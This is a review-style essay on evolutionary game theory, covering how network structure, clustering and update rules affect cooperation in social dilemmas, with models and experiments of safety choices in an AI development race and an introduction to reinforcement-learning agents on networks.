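Most borders in a simulation have corners. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, which is more than any cooperator can earn once T exceeds 1.6. For T between 1.6 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight edges while defectors push out from corners. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, describe this mixture in Nowak and May's model. *Meta-mimetism in Spatial Games* gives a higher range for the coexistence,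 from 1.8 to 2. The difference seems to arise because Nowak and May also let each agent play against itself, as Szabó and Fáth mention. This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's, which raises the limits to 9/5 (1.8) and 6/3 (2).

### Why hubs can favour cooperation

Every agent on a lattice has the same number of neighbours. Santos and Pacheco (2005), in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, simulated networks in which a few hubs have very many neighbours. Agents summed their payoffs and used the replicator rule from the ring example. According to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, cooperation dominated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, across the whole range of payoffs Santos and Pacheco tried.

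To see how hubs can have this effect, suppose two hubs have 20 leaves each, and half of each hub's leaves cooperate. One hub defects and the other cooperates, with T = 1.5. The defecting hub earns 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the cooperating hub earns 10. No leaf earns more than 1.5, so the leaves of both hubs tend to copy their hub. Once they all have, the defecting hub has no cooperating leaves left to exploit and earns 0, while the cooperating hub earns 20. If the two hubs are linked, the defecting hub earns another 1.5 from that link, but this is still far less than 20, so the defecting hub will eventually copy the cooperating one.

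The process can stall here. The newly cooperating hub earns 1 from the other hub, while each of its defecting leaves earns 1.5 by exploiting it, so the leaves don't copy it. If the hub is linked to two cooperating hubs, it earns 2 and the leaves start to copy it. Links among hubs therefore help cooperation spread. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, points out that hubs tend to be linked to each other in the kind of scale-free network Santos and Pacheco used.

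The effect doesn't require a scale-free network. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* reports that cooperation changed smoothly as the simulated networks went from ones where agents had fairly similar numbers of neighbours to scale-free ones.

### Averaged payoffs and costly links

The hubs in the example are worth copying because they play 20 games while a leaf plays one. If agents average their payoffs over their links instead of summing them, the cooperating hub starts with 0.5 and each of its defecting leaves has 1.5, so the hub is likely to copy a leaf and the leaf has no reason to copy the hub. Likewise, simulations with averaged payoffs have found that defectors easily invade the hubs and scale-free networks lose their advantage.

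Masuda kept summed payoffs but subtracted h from each agent's total for every link. With h = 1, the defecting hub in the example starts at 15 − 20 = −5 and the cooperating hub at −10, while no leaf scores below −1. The leaves are now more successful than the hubs, but only because they play fewer games.

Masuda's simulations compared scale-free networks of 5,000 agents, with eight links per agent on average, with random regular networks of degree eight. Half the agents cooperated at the start. The link cost made no difference on the regular networks, because everyone paid the same amount. On the scale-free networks it changed the outcome drastically:

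- Below h = 0.24, about a quarter of what two cooperators each earn from a link, hubs spread cooperation as Santos and Pacheco had found.
- At h = 0.3, scale-free networks produced more cooperation than regular ones only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1.
- At h = 1, the advantage was gone.
- From about h = 2, roughly half the agents were still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T.

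Masuda calls the apparent recovery in the last of these results spurious. Agents with few links lose little, so they rarely copy anyone and keep the behaviour the simulation gave them at the start, in some runs for more than 300,000 generations. A simulation can therefore show a lot of cooperation that the network did not produce.

Subtracting the same amount from every payoff leaves the dilemma intact, but it changes the outcome on a network with hubs, though not in a well-mixed population. Masuda notes that Tomassini and colleagues had also seen cooperation disappear when they rescaled the payoffs. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* argues more broadly that the result depends strongly on the dynamics of the game.

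The objection considerably narrows Santos and Pacheco's claim, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about their model. Hubs favour cooperation if an additional link is profitable on balance, as it may be for a trader who gains from each new customer. Masuda suggests that this condition fails in environmental problems and political conflicts, where the parties often have to take part and the best available outcome is only the least bad one. For a person with limited time, averaging payoffs across links is probably more realistic than summing them.

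### Do triangles shelter cooperators?

The scale-free networks in these simulations had almost no triangles, whereas in real social networks two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. This clustering could affect cooperation with or without hubs. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) tested this by comparing lattices with random regular networks of the same degree. With four neighbours per agent, the lattice has no triangles, and the two kinds of network gave similar results. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice has a clustering coefficient of 0.40 or 0.43 respectively, and it had a much stronger effect on cooperation than the random network did.

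Their explanation starts from an agent that has just copied a cooperator. In a clustered network, this agent is also linked to some of that cooperator's other neighbours, which probably cooperate too. It has several cooperating neighbours from the start and soon earns enough for others to copy it. In a network without triangles, the neighbour it copied may be its only cooperating neighbour.

The comparison also settles an earlier disagreement. Cohen and colleagues had found that random networks sustained cooperation as well as lattices did, while Ifti and colleagues had attributed high cooperation to clustering. Roca and colleagues point out that Cohen's group used lattices with four neighbours per agent, which have no clustering to remove, while Ifti's group used lattices with eight.

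But triangles can also harm cooperators, because they let one defector exploit several members of the same cluster. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, analysed small clusters under unconditional imitation. In the mildest dilemma they studied, a cooperator earns more than a defector if it has at least one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has.

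On a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours, three cooperators in an L shape each have two cooperating neighbours. The defector in the inner corner of the L has three, so it earns more than any of them and they all copy it. Four cooperators in a square spread until they fill the lattice, because each has three cooperating neighbours and no defector has more than two. In a random network, even three cooperators in a chain can survive, because the defectors around them usually have only one cooperating neighbour each.

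Whether cooperation gets started on a lattice therefore depends on whether a square of four happens to be there at the beginning. If a share p of 1,000 agents cooperates at random, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's estimate of that chance is

$$1-(1-p^4)^{1000}.$$

The chance that a random starting arrangement contains a square of cooperators is almost 1 when half the agents cooperate, but only about 10% when one in ten does. Even 10% overstates the chance that such a square survives, because other cooperators nearby can lead to its destruction. A defector that touches two members of the square and one cooperator outside it has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns more than the members do.

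Kuperman and Risau-Gusman also simulated networks with intermediate clustering. They started from rings and lattices and swapped links to change the clustering while keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same. They call the dependence on clustering "far from trivial". When half the agents cooperated at the start, the fully ordered networks ended with more cooperation than the random ones, but in many cases cooperation did not rise steadily with clustering between these extremes. Networks made from lattices also ended with more cooperation than networks made from rings with the same clustering coefficient.

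When only a tenth of the agents cooperated at the start, cooperation was more likely to die out on the ordered networks than on the random ones. When it survived, the final share of cooperators followed much the same pattern as before. So clustering made cooperation harder to start but usually more widespread once it had started, and a single clustering coefficient can't capture both effects.

### Clustering around hubs

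Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, combined high clustering with a scale-free degree distribution. They grew networks of 5,000 agents, sometimes linking a new agent to a neighbour of the agent it had just joined, which creates a triangle. By changing how often this happened, they varied the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.65 without changing the degree distribution. Agents used the replicator rule with the same payoffs as Nowak and May.

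At a clustering coefficient of 0.65, nearly all agents cooperated for values of T up to 2, but cooperation then fell to zero between T = 2 and T = 2.5. Without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose. This decline was slower than the drop in the clustered networks, and a few cooperators remained at values of T where the clustered networks had none.

Assenza and colleagues attribute both results to how the leaves are connected. In an unclustered network, a leaf may have only hubs as neighbours, so it copies whatever they do. In a clustered network, two leaves of the same hub are often linked to each other, and if both cooperate, they earn something from each other even when the hub defects. The leaves therefore don't all switch to defection when the hub defects temporarily.

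Cooperation collapses in highly clustered networks because defection reaches agents of every degree at about the same time. In unclustered networks, defection takes over agents with few links first and hubs last, so each increase in T removes only some of the remaining cooperators. A planner who saw only the results for T below 2 would think the clustered network was safer and would not expect the sudden collapse.

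These simulations summed payoffs while deducting nothing for links, so Masuda's objection presumably applies to them as well. Any results for T above 2 also deserve some caution, because two agents who take turns exploiting each other then earn more than two who always cooperate, and full cooperation is no longer the best outcome for the group.

### Long-range links

Roca and colleagues turned their lattices into small-world networks by reshuffling links with a probability of 1%. The final levels of cooperation were almost identical to those on the original lattices under all four update rules they compared. The population settled faster, though, because shortcuts let clusters of cooperators spread to distant places. In these simulations, small-world networks affected the final outcome through their clustering, not their short paths.

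Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that a very small amount of rewiring caused an abrupt drop in cooperation on a ring. A cluster of cooperators on a ring can grow only at its two ends, so a few redirected links at each end may be enough to stop it, whereas a cluster on a lattice can grow around the obstacle. Claims about the effect of shortcuts should therefore specify the original network.

### Topological traps

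Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, studied which groups of cooperators survive in Nowak and May's model. The payoffs and unconditional imitation were the same, and agents did not play against themselves. The simulations used two networks of 10,000 agents: a 100 × 100 lattice where each agent has eight neighbours, and a random regular network of degree eight. Half the agents cooperated at the start. For each value of T, Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations per network, stopped them at step 99, and used a program to classify every connected group of cooperators by its shape.

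| T | Cooperators, lattice | Cooperators, random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.45 | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.55 | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Both networks have the same number of agents, the same degree and the same rule, so the difference in the middle of the table comes from how the links are arranged. At T = 1.55, almost nine in ten agents cooperate on the lattice and almost none on the random network. Above T = 5/3, cooperation is more common on the random network but rare on both. At T = 1.70, an average of about two of the 10,000 agents per run still cooperate on the lattice, compared with about 40 on the random network.

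The groups of cooperators that survived on the lattice were all filled rectangles of at least 3 × 3 agents. In a 3 × 3 block, the agent in the centre earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5 and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, this defector earns more than the cooperators at the edge, but they keep cooperating because they all touch the centre, which earns more than the defector. The block can't grow, but it doesn't shrink either unless stray cooperators raise the payoffs of the defectors around it.

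Bricks cannot form in a random network. The most common surviving shape there was a star, in which a cooperator and its eight neighbours all cooperate. Each leaf earns only 1, but the centre earns 8, and a defector outside the star earns only T from its link to one leaf. The next most common shape was a pair of linked centres with 14 leaves between them. Segovia-Martin calls such shapes traps, because cooperation gets stuck in them.

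Few of these shapes form, because a random start rarely puts enough cooperators in the right places and stray cooperators tend to destroy unfinished shapes. At T = 1.70, the lattice averaged 0.23 surviving clusters per run and the random network about two. Segovia-Martin concludes that cooperation collapses because weaker shapes stop growing or die before they can merge, even though the strongest shapes remain viable.

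For T above 5/3, this follows fairly directly from the payoffs. The figures just below 5/3 are harder to interpret. Segovia-Martin attributes the low cooperation between 1.60 and 1.66 largely to clusters that were still growing, but too slowly to join up by step 99. But the calculation for the lattice showed that defectors at corners earn more than any cooperator in this range, so the mixture may be lasting rather than a stage in the clusters' growth. Longer runs would distinguish between the two explanations.

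### The snowdrift game

In *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, Hauert and Doebeli (2004) challenged the prevailing view that spatial structure helps cooperation. Roca and colleagues repeated this simulation on a lattice with eight neighbours, with R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T. In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, the share of cooperators settles at 2 − T, so half the agents cooperate at T = 1.5. On the lattice, the share was somewhat higher than this when T was low, but lower when T was medium or high.

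*Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) recounts Hauert and Doebeli's explanation of why cooperators form different patterns in two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in large, compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, an agent surrounded by agents who cooperate by shovelling does better by staying in the car, so clusters of cooperators break up into thin filaments.

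Roca and colleagues accept that clusters break up but doubt that the game alone can explain it. Nowak and May's payoffs, with S equal to P, lie on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Payoffs change continuously across that boundary, so it would be odd if a lattice strongly helped cooperation on one side and hindered it on the other.

Roca and colleagues found that the two studies had used different update rules. Nowak and May's agents copied their best-paid neighbour, and under this rule the eight-neighbour lattice increases cooperation in the snowdrift game as well, as Killingback and Doebeli had reported in 1996. Hauert and Doebeli's agents used the replicator rule, under which the lattice reduces cooperation. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, by Sysi-Aho and colleagues (2005), agents followed a third rule, best response. According to Roca and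 colleagues, the lattice then raised cooperation where Hauert and Doebeli's had lowered it, and lowered it where theirs had raised it.

*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) still describes it as known that spatial structure inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game. This is fair for most values of T under the replicator rule, but it seems too strong as a claim about the game in general.

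### Which results survive a change of rule

Roca and colleagues then systematically varied the game, the network and the rule. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. This gave 1,681 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. They ran each game 100 times on each network, with 10,000 agents and up to 10,000 rounds. The table gives their main findings for clustered lattices, compared with a well-mixed population.

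| Game | Copying the best-paid neighbour | Replicator rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Clearly more cooperation | Almost no effect |
| Snowdrift | More cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Stag hunt | Almost full cooperation | Much more cooperation |

The stag hunt is the only game in which the effect goes in the same direction under both rules. Roca and colleagues explain this by noting that the share of cooperators in an agent's neighbourhood can differ from the share in the whole population. Suppose that 45% of agents cooperate at the start of the earlier stag hunt, where the threshold is one half. A well-mixed population would end with no cooperators. On a lattice, some neighbourhoods start with 60% cooperators by chance, cooperation wins there, and clustering helps it spread.

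In the snowdrift game, cooperation falls when cooperators cluster together. Agents stop switching strategies when the local share of cooperators reaches the balance point, say one half. In a cluster, that happens while the share in the whole population is still lower.

Copying the neighbour with the highest payoff is a special case because the rule is deterministic. Straight borders between strategies therefore advance evenly, and a single small cluster of the right shape can take over the lattice. Under the replicator rule, borders become ragged and this advantage disappears.

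The finding that a lattice barely helps in the prisoner's dilemma under other update rules is largely compatible with the b/c > k rule, because that rule predicts an advantage in only a small part of the range that Roca and colleagues studied. In their units, a donation game with b/c = 8 has T = 1.14. On a network with eight neighbours per agent, the rule therefore predicts an advantage only for T between 1 and 1.14, and their prisoner's dilemmas go up to T = 2. An average over the whole range can show almost no effect even if a network does help when b/c is high. Roca and colleagues also found that the lattice had a smaller effect on every game under weak selection, when agents respond only weakly to payoff differences.

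Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, analysed a lattice model mathematically and found that space favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so not all the positive results are artefacts of simulation. This result, too, applies to one model with one rule.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient. Nowak and May's agents had no memory, foresight or concern for others, so none of these is necessary for cooperation to survive. A simulation can also refute a general claim, as Masuda did by changing a single cost. Because the computer records everything, researchers can check whether the proposed mechanism was operating, for example by looking at which agents switched first.

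Technical choices in a simulation can produce an apparent effect or hide a real one. In 1993, Huberman and Glance showed that cooperation disappeared from one of Nowak and May's examples when agents updated one at a time instead of all at once. Roca and colleagues ran all their simulations both ways and found that the update method seldom mattered. The exceptions were mostly snowdrift games under unconditional imitation, in a small region of the parameter space that includes the example Huberman and Glance chose.

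The length of a run can matter more. An earlier survey by Hauert concluded that the benefits of spatial structure hardly depended on the update rule. Roca and colleagues object that its simulations stopped after 48 rounds, whereas populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle under rules that involve chance. Masuda's frozen leaves show that even 5,000 rounds may not be enough for some networks.

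These simulations can't show which rule people follow when they change their behaviour. Because the results depend so much on the game, the network and that rule, Roca and colleagues recommend modelling all three for each practical case. The finding that comes closest to a general result is that clustered networks help cooperation in the stag hunt. The case for a clustered network is therefore stronger when the main problem is trusting others to join in than when it is resisting the temptation to exploit them.

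## Models of safe and unsafe conduct in a technology race

Developers racing to build a new technology must decide whether to spend time and money on preventing a disaster. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this choice for artificial intelligence, and later work extended their model to networks.

### The race between two developers

Two developers compete to finish a project that takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions at a cost of c or skips them and works s times as fast at no cost. The two share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

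Skipping precautions carries two risks. In each round, outsiders discover it with probability q. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. A developer who never takes precautions also has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. For a developer who skips precautions half the time, this probability is p/2.

| Own course / rival's course | Market income per round | Prize per round | Chance of keeping both |
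|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | b/2 − c | B/2W | 1 |
| Safe / unsafe | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe / safe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | sB/W | 1 − p |
| Unsafe / unsafe | (1 − q²)b/2 | sB/2W | 1 − p |

A developer's average payoff per round is the sum of its market income and its prize, multiplied by the chance of keeping both. Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

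Their main analysis uses a well-mixed population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Developers revise their strategies by the Fermi rule, under which a developer with payoff f₁ copies another with payoff f₂ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_2-f_1)}}.$$

The larger β is, the more reliably developers copy those who earn more. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random.

### A short race and a long race

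The outcome depends heavily on how long the race is. Both cases below use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. The short race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market provides. The long race takes a million rounds, so the prize adds only 0.01 per round.

| Own course / rival's course | Short race (p = 0.6, q = 0.5) | Long race (p = 0.1, q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
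| Safe / safe | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Safe / unsafe | 1.8 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe / safe | 60.5 | 0.88 |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 30.6 | 1.16 |

In the short race, a developer gets a higher payoff from being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers get 30.6 each, less than the 51 each would get if both were safe. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which safety is the cooperative choice.

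In the long race, a developer earns more by acting safely whatever its rival does, largely because it gets the whole market whenever outsiders catch its rival acting unsafely. Imitation therefore leads the population to safe conduct, even though two unsafe developers earn slightly more than two safe ones, since neither pays for precautions and disaster is unlikely.

For short races, the boundaries between these situations are simple. An unsafe population wins prizes s times as fast but keeps only a share 1 − p of them, so everyone does better with safety if (1 − p)s is less than 1, or

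$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

For imitation to favour safety, the risk has to be higher still:

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When p is below 0.33, developers take the risk and are better off than if they had all acted safely. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they still take the risk, although they would all be better off acting safely. Above 0.78, they act safely without outside intervention. Within the middle range, the game becomes a stag hunt once p exceeds about 0.67, because a developer with a safe rival then does better by being safe too.

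Conditional safety doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because one safe round at the start is enough to lose the prize to an unsafe rival, even though the player copies the rival afterwards. In a long race it can lower them a great deal. If outsiders never discover unsafe work (q = 0), an all-safe population is better off when p exceeds 0.5. Conditional safety beats unsafe conduct when p exceeds 0.25, while unconditional safety does so only when p exceeds 0.64.

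Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote safety in some races and risk-taking in others, but they compare only the developers' own payoffs. An extension in which a disaster also hurts the safe rival leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged and still omits people outside the race. Under the model's assumptions, an unsafe population in the short race with p = 0.1 earns about 69 per developer per round, while a safe one earns 51. Safe conduct is therefore better for society if unsafe work causes outsiders more than about 18 in expected damage per developer per round.

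### The race on a network

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, asked whether network structure could partly replace regulation. In their simulations, each developer races every neighbour separately, sums the payoffs, and may copy a randomly chosen neighbour's strategy under the Fermi rule with β = 1. They left out conditional safety, so each developer starts with a randomly assigned strategy of either always safe or always unsafe.

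They compared four kinds of network:

- a well-mixed population of 100
- a square lattice of 1,024 with four neighbours each
- a scale-free network of 1,000 with few triangles
- a scale-free network of 1,000 with many triangles

The scale-free networks averaged four links per developer, to match the lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free kind and ran each setting 25 times per network, for 10,000 generations.

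The lattice hardly changed anything. In short races, some safe conduct appeared near the upper end of the middle range, where the well-mixed population had none, but the boundary moved only slightly. Lattices with eight neighbours gave much the same result. A small improvement in that part of the range makes sense, because the race there is a stag hunt, the game in which lattices helped most reliably in earlier simulations. The lack of a larger effect isn't surprising either, because the Fermi rule compares two neighbours directly, and rules of this kind did not help cooperation on regular networks in the mathematical results.

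Scale-free networks made a much larger difference. In short races, safe conduct survived at considerably lower disaster risks than on the lattice, and the network with many triangles did better than the one with few. The range of risks that required regulation shrank but did not disappear. At the lower end of the middle range, the hubs helped little.

The mechanism is the familiar one, in which a hub's neighbours copy it and their choices then affect its payoff. With the short-race payoffs above, a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 1,020, while an unsafe hub with 20 unsafe neighbours earns 612. The mechanism also has its familiar weakness, since the scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links.

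Their account of long races is less consistent. They summarise the results as a reduction in unsafe conduct for almost all parameters, in both short and long races. But their detailed discussion of long races describes more risk-taking on scale-free networks, mostly where it benefits the developers and sometimes where it doesn't. The detailed discussion fits better with their finding that hubs in long races prefer the unsafe course whether or not it is collectively better. The claim that unequal networks make developers safer is therefore much better supported for short races.

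Selection is also much stronger in the short race, although β is the same. Payoff differences there are often in the tens or hundreds, and under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a difference of just 5 gives a 99% probability of copying. In the long race, differences are often below 1 per link, so chance matters more. The two sets of results therefore differ in how closely developers follow payoffs as well as in the length of the race.

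### Safe developers at the hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers always follow the safe course, starting with the most connected, to see how the others responded.

In a short race with p = 0.5, where everyone would be better off acting safely, safety rose sharply as the researchers fixed the hubs as safe. It rose more slowly as they added the best-connected of the medium-sized developers, and then levelled off. When they fixed the same top 10% in reverse order, starting with the least connected, safety did not rise sharply at first, so the position of the safe developers mattered as well as their number. In a well-mixed population, fixed safe developers had very little effect on the rest.

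At p = 0.1, where developers gain from taking the risk, fixing the hubs to act safely reduced unsafe conduct more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues regard this as an advantage for a regulator who does not know the true risk, because a few safe hubs help considerably if the risk is high and reduce innovation only slightly if it is low.

In long races, a single safe developer (0.1% of the population) at the largest hub was enough in most runs to make all developers act safely, including in races where they would have earned more by taking the risk.

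In one test of short races, the researchers made 10% of the high-degree developers always choose safety and added ten million to their payoffs, so that their neighbours would almost always copy them. The bonus improved the outcome only very slightly compared with fixing their behaviour alone. Paying well-connected developers to be safe may therefore add little once they are committed to it.

### How far the model fits frontier AI

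The network results hold only when there are many developers and some have far more links than others. Only a handful of firms build the most capable AI systems, and each can watch all the others, so they form something close to a complete network, which has no hubs.

Han and colleagues' supplement covers a case nearer to this one, in which N teams race for the same prize. The lower threshold in a short race stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one becomes

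$$1-\frac{1}{s\,N\,(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N)}.$$

With s = 1.5, imitation favours safety only above a disaster risk of 0.78 for two teams, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. The dilemma widens as teams are added because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. This version still draws its teams from a population of 100 that learn from each other, so it is not a model of five firms. But it suggests that an open race among a few rivals is harder to keep safe than a race between two, which is the opposite of the encouraging result for scale-free networks.

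A second difficulty is that the model adds up a developer's payoffs from all its races, so a hub with 20 links, which runs 20 races at once, can win 20 prizes. This may describe a company that sells different products in many markets, the comparison Cimpeanu and colleagues draw, but not a contest for one decisive lead, where having more rivals does not create more prizes. Their suggestion that policy might increase inequality among developers therefore seems particularly risky, since it could concentrate the industry without producing the benefit.

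Third, developers in the model imitate a neighbour's strategy because the neighbour earns more, whereas frontier firms can respond to a rival's conduct before anyone knows whether it was profitable. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Matching a rival's move resembles conditional safety, which the network simulations left out, and does not require a hub.

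Firms that pledge to act safely may not do so, though, and conditional safety did not change the thresholds in short races. Binding agreements look more promising. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory: the mathematics of evolution and collective behaviours*, reports that modelled firms can reach good outcomes without over-regulation when they may join a safety agreement that sanctions only members who break it.

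### Do players behave as the model assumes?

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues presented further work on the model in *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development* at a conference in 2022. Two studies from 2026 examine how individual players decide, without modelling a network.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses how 338 people played a two-player race online. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. The leader at the end won 100 points but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

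The researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis, was that people tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. When a player had just played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

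The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, players made fewer unsafe moves when they were further ahead, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead was different and could even reverse. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, these are associations within a changing game, so they don't establish what caused each choice, but they do suggest that a realistic model should let developers react to their rivals.

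Language models behave differently from one another in this race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human data. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk, it played unsafely less often when it was last (50%) than when it led (63%).

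Pham and colleagues also found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety. A network simulation that gives every such agent the same copying rule would not capture these differences.

The hub results may apply better to the wider AI industry than to its frontier. Many companies build products for several markets, and some have far more competitors and imitators than others. Before relying on a few such companies to spread safe practice, a regulator would need to know that additional markets raise a company's total profit and that smaller competitors copy its precautions as well as its products.

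## Reinforcement-learning agents on fixed and self-chosen networks

The developers in the race model copy whoever earns more. A reinforcement-learning agent instead tries out actions and learns to prefer those that have earned it high rewards. It doesn't need to know what anyone else earns, so some of the reasons why networks helped copiers cooperate no longer apply.

### Learning from one's own reward

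Most of the studies below use Q-learning or a close relative. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. When it takes the action, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, it updates the value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate α sets how far new experience replaces the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent also explores by sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse.

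Suppose an agent has four neighbours and plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. It makes the same move towards all four and sums its payoffs. The situation counts as good if at least two neighbours cooperated in the last round, and bad otherwise. All values start at zero, α and γ are both 0.5, and the agent starts in the good situation.

1. The agent cooperates, and so do two neighbours. It earns 6 − 4 = 2 and the situation stays good. The value of cooperating becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1.
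2. The agent tries defecting while two neighbours cooperate. It earns 6 and the situation stays good. The value of defecting becomes 0.5 × (6 + 0.5 × 1) = 3.25.
3. The agent defects again, but now all four neighbours defect too. It earns nothing and the situation turns bad. The value of defecting in a good situation falls to 0.5 × 3.25 = 1.63.

One more experience like the third would reduce the value of defecting to 0.81, below that of cooperating. If the neighbours had kept cooperating regardless, defecting would still have the higher value. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether its neighbours respond to its actions.

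Arguments based on copying, such as the one behind the b/c > k rule, don't carry over unchanged to learners, because they rest on comparisons between different agents, each with its own neighbours. A learner compares two of its own actions with the same neighbours. However many of its four neighbours cooperate, defecting earns it 4 more in that round, and being in a cluster of cooperators doesn't stop it from discovering this. A high-earning hub no longer serves as a model either, because its neighbours don't copy it. But exploration gives learners one advantage, since it can bring cooperation back after it has died out.

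A fixed network can still support cooperation if neighbours reciprocate. Suppose that they all play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Per neighbour, an agent earns b − c in every round if it always cooperates, and b once and then nothing if it always defects. Cooperating is better when (b − c)/(1 − γ) exceeds b, or

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b}.$$

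The number of neighbours has dropped out.

### Whether the type of fixed network still matters

An early comparison suggested that network structure hardly affects whether cooperation emerges. In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies*, Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2007) simulated the prisoner's dilemma on random, regular, small-world, scale-free and modular networks. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T between 3 and 6, and agents averaged their payoffs over their neighbours.

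When agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, small changes to the network had large effects on cooperation. In one example with 225 agents, replacing 37 of the 900 links completely changed how many agents cooperated and where. Agents that copied cooperated more on small-world networks when T was low and more on scale-free networks when T was above 3.7. They hardly cooperated on either when T was above 4.5. Q-learners cooperated at about the same level on both networks, even when T was very high.

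To find out why, Wang and colleagues added features of Q-learning to the copying rule. When agents copied the neighbour with the highest total payoff over all past rounds, cooperation rose but the gap between network types widened. The gap narrowed when agents also had a 0.02% chance of doing the opposite of what that neighbour did. In a network of 2,500 agents, that is one reversal every two rounds on average, which is enough to keep reintroducing cooperation where it has disappeared.

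The stability under Q-learning may be partly due to how quickly the agents stopped exploring. Their choices were almost random at first and became less so as a "temperature" fell. The method divides this temperature, initially 10,000, by the round number in every round, so it drops below 1 in the eighth round and reaches its floor in the eleventh. From then on, agents nearly always took whichever action had done better so far, and each new reward changed their estimates less. If many agents settled this early, the network and the temptation to defect would barely affect cooperation, which is what the study found. Masuda's leaves similarly kept their starting behaviour for thousands of generations.

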